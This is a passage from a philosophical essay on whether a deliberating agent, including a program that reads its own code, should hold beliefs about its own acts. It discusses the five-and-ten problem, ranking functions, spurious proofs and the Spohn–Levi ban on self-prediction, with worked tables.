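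A second problem arises for an agent that hasn't yet worked out what p returns. Any agent with ranks on sentences believes whatever follows from its beliefs, so if it fully trusts the axioms, its hardware and its reading of the program, it is already certain of its act. It can be unsure only if it doubts one of them, whereas a person can be unsure of the answer to a long sum without doubting arithmetic.

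Huber proves that every ranking of the sentences of a countable language comes from a ranking of the language's models, which are the logically possible ways of making its sentences true or false. He shows that there is a unique minimal ranking of models that does this, though it may have to give some models rank ∞. Ranking sentences therefore still involves worlds, which can break the laws of arithmetic but not those of logic.

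### Impossible worlds

The agent could also recognise worlds that break the laws of logic. In one such world, p's instructions lead to "take the $5", but p returns "take the $10". The ranking axioms need no change, because they concern only sets of worlds and the lowest ranks in them. The world in which the agent takes the $10 and gets $10 can again have rank 3, and the conditional ranks are as before.

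But the agent must decide how much logic to give up. If there is a world for every combination of sentences, in some worlds the agent takes the $10 and doesn't take a note. The agent can then infer nothing from supposing that it takes the $10, and its beliefs can be any collection of sentences. If the agent recognises only worlds with subtle errors, someone has to say which errors are subtle, and neither the AGM postulates nor the ranking axioms bear on that.

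Francesco Berto has developed a theory of belief revision that is hyperintensional, meaning that it distinguishes between logically equivalent sentences. It uses only possible worlds, together with subject matters. After accepting A, a person believes B only if B is true in the relevant A-worlds and concerns nothing that A doesn't concern. Accepting a contradiction therefore doesn't commit her to believing everything. If A describes an act the agent has ruled out, there are no A-worlds, so the agent would believe every sentence on the subject of A, including contradictory ones, and would have no view about anything else. If the payoff is part of the subject of taking the $10, the agent expects both $10 and nothing, and if it isn't, the agent has no expectation about it. Berto's theory models people with limited logical powers, and an agent would need more than this theory to choose its acts.

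Work on decision theory applies the idea more directly to an agent's own acts. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* lists three earlier solutions to the problem, one of which, modal UDT, uses models in which false statements are true. The paper's example is a model in which Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, is inconsistent. Such models exist because the axioms can't prove their own consistency. They contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones, and one of these can stand for a proof of a contradiction. An agent that acts on the results of a proof search may therefore act differently in one of these models.

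This gives the agent alternatives without breaking any law of logic. It works only for an idealised agent whose search is unlimited, because arithmetic proves the result of every computation that halts, so an ordinary program returns the same result in every model of arithmetic.

### A proof as evidence

People who have checked a proof can still imagine finding a mistake in it. An agent might likewise believe a proof's conclusion with great but finite firmness. It would then believe that it will not perform the other acts, but it would not rule them out. The earlier result about growing surer of a choice would apply, so the agent's expectations of the alternatives would not change.

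With a spurious proof, this works only if the agent accepts the right sentence. Suppose the agent has the original ranks and gives the proof a firmness of 10. It can apply that firmness to "I take the $5" or to P, the proof's conclusion. P is false only in the world where the agent takes the $10 and gets $10.

| World | Before | After accepting "I take the $5" | After accepting P |
|---|---|---|---|
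| Takes the $5, gets $5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the $10, gets $10 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Takes the $10, gets nothing | 4 | 11 | 4 |

Either way, the agent believes P with firmness 10. If it accepted "I take the $5", it still believes with firmness 1 that taking the $10 would bring $10. If it accepted P, it believes with firmness 6 that taking the $10 would bring nothing, and it takes the $5.

The agent can avoid the mistake by checking the proof, which reaches P by showing that the agent takes the $5. It also avoids the mistake if it trusts its knowledge of the payoffs more than it trusts the proof. For example, if getting nothing for the $10 had rank 30, it would still have rank 30 after the agent accepted P, and the agent would still expect $10.

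A firmness of 10 may seem too low for a proof, since enough ordinary evidence could outweigh it. Spohn's ranks can go higher because they are ordinal numbers, which continue after all the finite ones with ω, ω + 1 and so on. *Ordinal Conditional Functions* suggests using these infinite ranks for beliefs that people hold however much evidence builds up against them. If the agent accepts "I take the $5" with firmness ω, the two worlds where it takes the $10 have ranks ω and ω + 1. Subtracting ω from each leaves 0 and 1, so the agent still expects to get $10 if it takes the $10. No finite amount of evidence overturns its belief that it will take the $5, but taking the $10 isn't ruled out.

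With these numbers, however, the order of addition matters, since ω + 1 is larger than ω but 1 + ω equals ω. Suppose taking the $10 has rank ω and a forgery has rank 1. "The agent takes the $10 and it is forged" then has rank ω + 1 if the forgery's rank is added second, but only ω if it is added first. In the second case, a forgery would no longer be surprising given that the agent takes the $10. Hild and Spohn's method of measuring ranks also excludes gaps that are infinitely large compared with others.

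Treating proofs as evidence also requires worlds where the agent takes the $10. An agent has no such worlds if it is certain of its program and all its worlds obey logic and arithmetic, so it needs one of the other remedies too. It is also unclear how far uncertainty removes the difficulties that come from Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports Stuart Armstrong's observation that one of these difficulties, which affects agents that have to prove their actions meet some standard, doesn't arise for agents that reason with probabilities. But *Embedded Agency* warns that in the five-and-ten problem the spurious proof often survives uncertainty. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the two notes can make the same argument about the cases where it does.

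## Whether a deliberating agent should have beliefs about its own acts

Every difficulty so far arose because the agent had an opinion about what it would do. Some philosophers think an agent should have no such opinion while it is still deciding. If they are right, a deliberating agent never assigns probability 0 to an act it could still choose, and never has to work out what would happen if it took an act it believes it will not take.

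### Spohn's ban on probabilities for acts

Eleven years before he published ranking functions, Spohn stated in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977) the principle that a decision model must not assign subjective probabilities to acts, apart from trivial ones such as P(A|A) = 1. By an act he meant something the model treats as completely under the agent's control.

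One of Spohn's two arguments is that an agent's probabilities for its own acts play no role in its choice. The agent picks the act it likes most, which depends on what it thinks each act would lead to and how much it would like the results. An observer therefore couldn't work out these probabilities from the agent's choices or preferences, and Spohn thought a decision model should contain only what an observer can work out from them.

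The other argument is that betting odds cannot measure how likely an agent thinks its own acts are. Suppose the agent would rather have the $10 note than the $5 note, and someone offers it a bet that it will take the $5. If the bet costs $12 and pays $18, the agent can accept it, take the $5 and end up with $11, which is better than $10. If the bet costs $4 and pays $6, the same plan leaves it with only $7, so the agent declines the bet and takes the $10. The odds are the same in both cases, but the agent's answer differs because it depends only on the net gain.

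People say things like "I'm very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter". Spohn read this as a prediction about circumstances, meaning that the speaker thinks it unlikely that the winter will be warm or that someone will offer him 1,000 marks to wear shorts. Once he has to decide whether to wear them, the remark is out of place.

The ban also covers anything that depends on the act. In Pruss's coin example, the agent's probability for heads would reveal its probability for loading the coin:

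P(L) = (P(heads) − P(heads|F)) / (P(heads|L) − P(heads|F)).

Suppose an agent can load a coin (L), which lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.25. If P(heads) is 0.45, then P(L) is (0.45 − 0.5) / (0.25 − 0.5), or 0.2. So an agent with no probability for loading the coin can't have one for heads either.

Spohn preferred a model of Peter Fishburn's in which each act has its own probability measure over consequences. Loading the coin gives probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, and leaving it fair gives 1/2 and 1/2. The calculation never divides by the probability of an act, so loading the coin is worth $2 whatever the agent is going to do. Spohn saw a drawback in measurement, since deriving a whole family of measures from an agent's preferences "would mean pulling an elephant out of the hat". The model also has a drawback for an agent wondering what an act would bring, because it takes the 1/4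 as given, just as Pruss's separate suppositional functions would.

### Levi's argument from what counts as an option

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the same ban with a different argument, which applies to the two notes as follows.

1. Suppose the agent prefers the $10 and has a probability for taking it, which equals the odds at which it would bet.
2. Someone offers it a bet that pays $1 if it takes the $10. It now has four options, since it can combine either note with accepting or declining the bet.
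3. At any price below $1, its best option is to accept the bet and take the $10. So the highest price it would pay is $1.
4. The probability that it takes the $10 is therefore 1, and the agent is certain that it will.
5. Taking the $5 is then no longer a serious possibility for the agent, so it is not an option.
6. The same reasoning applies to every decision. Only the best options are ever available, and the principles of rational choice never exclude anything.

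Levi avoids the last step by denying that a deliberating agent has probabilities for its options. On his view, an agent could coherently have them as long as it never used them to calculate expected values, but then they would be useless to it.

Step 5 depends on what Levi calls the weak thesis, that an agent must regard each of its options as a serious possibility while choosing. An option with probability 0 can still be a serious possibility, since the agent may disbelieve that it will take the option without ruling it out. In terms of ranks, the agent may give an option any finite rank but not rank ∞. One of Pruss's suggestions for the coin is stricter than the weak thesis. He wonders whether decision theory applies only to agents that give every option positive probability.

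The argument from betting doesn't apply to ranks either, because ranks aren't betting odds. Levi acknowledges in a note that grades of disbelief like Shackle's and Spohn's don't serve to calculate expected values. Anyone who wants to extend the ban to ranks therefore has to rely on Spohn's other argument, which does apply to them because an act's own rank doesn't affect the act's worth.

### The five-and-ten table without self-prediction

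There are two ways to extend the ban to ranking functions. The agent can give every open act rank 0, so that it has no view on which one it will perform. Or it can remove acts from the domain of its ranking function and keep a separate ranking function for each act, as in Fishburn's model.

| World | With a belief about the act | Every open act at rank 0 | A separate ranking for each act |
|---|---|---|---|
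| Takes the $5, gets $5 | 0 | 0 | 0 (ranking for the $5) |
| Takes the $10, gets $10 | 3 | 0 | 0 (ranking for the $10) |
| Takes the $10, gets nothing | 4 | 1 | 1 (ranking for the $10) |

In all three cases the agent expects with firmness 1 to get $10 if it takes the $10, because shifting the ranks of all of an act's worlds by the same amount doesn't change the ranks conditional on that act. The agent loses only its belief that it will take the $5 and get $5. With every act at rank 0, it still believes with firmness 1 that it won't end up with nothing, but with separate rankings it has no view on that until it has chosen.

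The ban is harder to apply when the act is evidence of something else. In the earlier case of the machine that couldn't spend a $10 note if it had a fault, there are two ways to bring taking the $10 down to rank 0:

| World | Before | The agent lowers all the worlds where it takes the $10 | The agent drops its view of how it chooses when sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, takes the $5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
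| No fault, takes the $10 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Fault, takes the $5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fault, takes the $10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the middle column, the agent no longer believes that its circuits are sound, because a world with the fault now has rank 0. Conditional on taking the $10, it still believes with firmness 2 that it has the fault, so it takes the $5. In the last column, it still believes that its circuits are sound. Conditional on taking the $10, it now believes with firmness 1 that its circuits are sound and that it can spend the money, so it takes the $10.

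So the ban helps this agent if it removes the agent's opinion about how a sound agent chooses, but not if the agent merely suspends belief about the act. Under Spohn's own formula, an agent with no probability for the act could have none for the fault either, since the act is evidence of the fault. A machine with a good diagnostic report on its circuits would have to disregard the report as soon as it had a choice to make.

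### Agents that predict themselves

The weakness of the ban is clearest when an agent starts to deliberate. Suppose that on Monday it has good evidence that it will probably take the $10 on Tuesday. Levi allows it to assign this a probability, because Tuesday's options aren't open to it yet. On Tuesday the agent has to give up that probability, although it has the same evidence and has learned nothing that undermines it. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, suggests that a defender could explain this by dividing the mind into a part that predicts and a part that chooses, and keeping predictions about its present options from the second part. But he sees no reason to withhold these predictions unless they do some harm.

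He also objects to both arguments from betting. In the version of Spohn's argument with the notes, the agent accepts the $12 bet only if it is sure that it would then take the $5, which requires being sure that it will choose rationally. But an agent that is sure of this and can work out which act is best is also certain that it won't perform the others, which the weak thesis forbids.

Rabinowicz objects to Levi that being willing to do two things together doesn't mean being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but if he doubts that he will change lanes, he shouldn't accelerate. Likewise, an agent that would take the $10 and pay nearly $1 for the bet may not want the bet if it doubts that it will take the $10. Levi replies that this doubt can't arise, since the agent controls both the bet and the act. If the agent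 can only bet on what it will do, and can't decide it, then it isn't deliberating.

Rabinowicz grants that an agent has no ordinary betting odds for its present options, because the offer of a bet changes what it is likely to do. He concludes that a probability isn't always a betting rate. This is more plausible than concluding that the agent has no such probability, because offers of bets also change beliefs that nobody wants to rule out. Someone who is offered a bet on a horse may suspect that the other person knows something about the race, and become less confident that the horse will win.

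Rabinowicz describes a kind of bet that wouldn't interfere. The agent commits to a bet on its own act without any idea whether it will have to buy or sell. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.3 chance that it will take the $5, and the bet pays $10 if it does. At a price of $4 it would expect to lose $1 by buying, and at $2 it would expect to lose $1 by selling. If it judges the commitment by the worse case, it accepts only at $3, which reveals its probability of 0.3. He concedes that people are hardly ever so uncertain about what a commitment will require, so this isn't a practical way to measure an agent's probabilities.

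Rabinowicz answers Spohn's claim that an agent's probabilities for its own acts have no role by pointing out that an agent can save time by not thinking much about an unattractive option it is unlikely to choose. These probabilities also matter in Death in Damascus, where they determine which act has the higher value. In the version Gallow discusses in *Decision and foreknowledge*, Death is waiting in whichever city, Aleppo or Damascus, he predicted the agent would go to, and his predictions are extremely reliable. If the agent is 70% sure that it will go to Aleppo, it should be about 70% sure that Death is there. By causal decision theory, it should then go to Damascus. But as it leans towards Damascus, it becomes surer that Death is there, and Aleppo looks better.

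Under the ban, the traveller cannot assign a probability to where Death is, since that would imply a probability for the traveller's own act. Levi accepts such consequences and denies that Newcomb's problem, another case with a reliable predictor, is a proper decision problem. Someone who thinks the traveller does face a choice has a reason to reject the ban.

Jim Joyce defends self-prediction in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002). *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) reports that he agrees that "I'm likely to do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But he thinks an agent can avoid this reasoning by keeping an act's probability out of the calculation of expected utilities. He also holds that, unusually, an agent's belief about what it will decide can make itself true. As the $10 comes to look better, the agent grows more confident that it will decide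 to take it, and this confidence is evidence that it will. The agent has decided when it becomes certain. Until then, Joyce says, it may ignore any other evidence about what it is likely to do.

Joyce's freedom would help an agent that expects to take the $5 only because it always has. But a belief that it will take the $5 can make itself true, just as a belief that it will take the $10 can, so the evidence favours neither. The agent has to decide by its preferences, and for that it must already expect something of the $10. Joyce's freedom doesn't help an agent that has lost this expectation.

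Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. Joyce counts an agent's growing inclination to do something as a belief about what it will do. Frank Ramsey, whose theory measured beliefs by choices between gambles, would have counted it as part of an intention. He described whether to do p as "not being an intellectual problem" for the person deciding. On either description, a deliberating agent doesn't reach its decision by weighing evidence about itself. Liu and Price add that if a digital assistant predicted a person's behaviour from her shopping and restaurant bookings, the system made up of the two would easily have probabilities for what she is about to do. They ask defenders of the ban why she couldn't use the same records herself.

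Hájek opposes the ban more firmly in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rebutting the main arguments for it and suggesting several theoretical uses for these probabilities. In Katia Vavova's summary, he also argues that the ban conflicts with widely accepted principles in epistemology and decision theory. If he is right, agents can be sure of what they will do while they are still choosing, and the theory has to allow for this.

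### Foreseen acts that are still options

Levi's fifth step treats an act that the agent is certain not to perform as an act it cannot choose. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, offers an account of ability that separates the two. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she wants or believes, while someone who reaches a junction will go left or right depending on her beliefs and desires. In the sense that matters for decision theory, an agent can perform an act if, with some other beliefs and desires, it would make a decision that brings the act about. An agent that is sure to take the $5 can take the $10 in this sense, because it would take the $10 if it expected more from doing so. Schwarz notes that this kind of ability doesn't require freedom from causes, and that designers of artificial agents assume that an agent's actions are predictable from its internal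 structure and inputs.

An option also has to be described in the right way. Schwarz proposes three conditions:

- The agent can make every option true.
- For anything that the agent can make true, some option would bring it about.
- No option follows from another, so "raise a hand" is not a further option beside "raise the left hand".

An option also shouldn't include facts the agent is unsure of. If the note is genuine, "take a genuine $10 note" describes what the agent would in fact do, but getting nothing has rank ∞ conditional on that option, even if the agent believes the note is forged.

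An option's description can also include too little. Schwarz imagines someone who gets a reward for closing her eyes unintentionally and a punishment for closing them intentionally. She decides to keep them open. If she closes them after all, she will probably have done so unintentionally, so "I close my eyes" looks like an attractive option, even though choosing to close them wouldn't earn the reward. The agent that would turn right only because of a cosmic ray has the opposite problem. Its forecast for turning right describes an accident, which is worse than what would happen if it chose to turn right. It might do better to consider "I decide to turn right", but this doesn't help if the cosmic ray's damage would also affect its decisions. Schwarz objects to treating options as decisions or attempts, and suggests that the model should contain special option propositions that don't describe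 anything.

Gallow considers an agent whose knowledge of its act comes from outside. The agent can take $1 or $100, and an oracle that sees the future tells it that it will take the $1. Gallow says it should take the $100, because the prophecy changes neither what it wants nor what it believes each choice would bring. As it deliberates, forms the intention to take the $100 and watches itself carry this out, it should become more confident that the oracle was wrong or that it misremembers the prophecy. He compares this to the case of someone who knows he will oversleep and miss a meeting, and who concludes that he has no reason to get up. That person's knowledge depends on his staying in bed, so he can't use it as a reason for staying there.

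This advice makes sense for an agent with ranks as long as it is less than absolutely certain of the prophecy. If the agent accepts the prophecy with firmness 4, taking the $100 has rank 4, and supposing that it takes the $100, it expects to get $100. If it had given that act rank ∞, it could not evaluate the act or learn from its own movements that the oracle was wrong.

Ranks also help with another of Gallow's cases. An oracle tells a man who is considering smoking that his lungs will blacken. Smoking would blacken them, and blackened lungs would probably lead to cancer. He may think that he might as well smoke. Suppose that a mistaken prophecy would surprise him to degree 2 and that another cause of blackened lungs would surprise him to degree 5. Given that he doesn't smoke, clear lungs then have rank 2 − 2 = 0 and blackened lungs have rank 5 − 2 = 3. He therefore expects clear lungs if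 he doesn't smoke, which gives him a good reason not to. If he thought it more likely that he had a genetic condition that blackens the lungs than that the oracle was mistaken, he would expect blackened lungs even without smoking.

### Spohn's models of the agent's own decision

In 1977 Spohn ruled out giving probabilities to an agent's own acts in its decision model, but he later allowed the agent to do so in a second kind of model. The agent still compares its acts in an ordinary decision model, without giving them probabilities. But it can also use what Spohn calls a reflexive model, which includes its own decision situation (the beliefs and desires from which it decides) as a cause of its act and gives acts probabilities like any other event.

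Spohn applied his reflexive model to Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The agent may also take an open box containing $1,000. Causal decision theorists usually recommend taking both, since the agent can no longer affect what is in the closed box. In this model, the agent's decision situation influences both the prediction and the act, and Spohn argued that a causal decision theorist could then take only the closed box.

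For games, he proposed dependency equilibria, in which the players' acts have a joint probability distribution, so that one player's act may be evidence about the other's. The distribution is an equilibrium if every act with positive probability has the highest expected utility, conditional on performing it, of any act open to that player. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, suppose both players are certain to cooperate. Each gets 3. To see whether defecting would be better, a player has to condition on defecting, which has probability 0.

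Spohn's solution is to approach the distribution through others in which every combination of acts has a positive probability, and to compare the limits of the expected utilities. With a small number ε that shrinks towards 0, the probabilities might be:

| Combination | Probability | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 − ε − 2ε² | 0.9898 |
| Both defect | ε | 0.01 |
| Only the first player defects | ε² | 0.0001 |
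| Only the second player defects | ε² | 0.0001 |

Given that the first player defects, the second also defects with probability ε / (ε + ε²), which is about 0.99 when ε is 0.01 and approaches 1 as ε shrinks. The first player's expected utility therefore approaches 1 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. The exponents of ε are the ranks 0, 1, 2 and 2 of a ranked probability, which would give the same answer directly. A finite rank is therefore enough to give the unplayed act an expected utility.

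The definition requires only that some suitable sequence exist. If ε and ε² were swapped, the second player would almost certainly cooperate when the first defected, and defecting would be worth close to 5. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as is every Nash equilibrium, because sequences in which the players' choices are independent are allowed. So a player can't learn from the definition what to expect if she defects. Spohn traced the dependence between the acts to a causal connection between the players' decision situations, and a player who has no reason to believe in such a connection has no reason to expect the other player to match her defection.

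### Acts outside deliberation

If Spohn's original ban is right, it applies only while the agent is deciding. Once the agent has decided, it normally expects to do what it chose. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes this expectation from an ordinary forecast because it rests on the agent's reasons for acting, not on evidence about what is likely. By contrast, someone with a chip in her brain may predict that its operators will send her for a walk at lunchtime without having decided to go.

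An agent may want to check such a decision. Suppose it has settled on the $5 and believes with firmness 3 that it will take it. It still expects $10 supposing it takes the $10, so it can see that it has made a mistake. A defender of the ban could say that the agent should first reopen the question and suspend its belief about the act, but its reason for reopening the question is that the $10 now looks better. A finite rank is enough for this check unless the act is evidence of something else that affects the outcome, in which case the agent also needs to know what causes what, like the agent with the fault.

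An agent explains a decision by citing what it expected of the acts it rejected. For example, it might say that it left the $10 because it thought the note was forged. The conditional ranks it had when it chose are enough for this explanation, even if they were mistaken. If the agent has since learned that the note was genuine, it can recover those ranks by reversing the change, provided it accepted the news with finite firmness.

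When an agent plans ahead, an act's own rank can even affect her choice. Suppose the driver who would not overtake on the blind bend is still at home, choosing between that road and a longer one. A collision caused by her overtaking has rank 8, as before, so she can reasonably take the road with the bend. If she had no view on whether she would overtake, the collision would have rank 2. Levi allows her to predict her later choice because it isn't open to her yet. Ramsey thought that one could do this only "by dissociating one's future self".

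Once she reaches the bend, she can keep to her plan without reconsidering it, or reopen it if something changes. If she reopens it, her belief that she won't overtake no longer counts, and she has to compare staying behind with overtaking, which has a collision rank of 2. Finite ranks are enough for both stages. If she had given overtaking rank ∞ when she made the plan, she couldn't reopen the question in an emergency.

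An agent that can read its own program may find out what it will do before it has finished deciding, whether or not it should have that belief. Giving the other act a finite rank is enough here too, unless taking that act would be evidence of a fault that spoils the result. If the agent has proved beyond doubt what it will choose, it needs one of the remedies for proved choices. A designer could also follow Rabinowicz's suggestion about the two parts of the mind and stop the predicting part from reporting to the choosing part.

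Even an agent with full access to its program can't always predict what it will do. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that, if an agent is free to choose between its options, full information about it and its situation won't always make its act predictable, even if it doesn't choose at random. One example is an agent that predicts its own act and then does the opposite. It can't predict its act correctly, for the same reason that the chicken rule keeps an agent ignorant of its own act.
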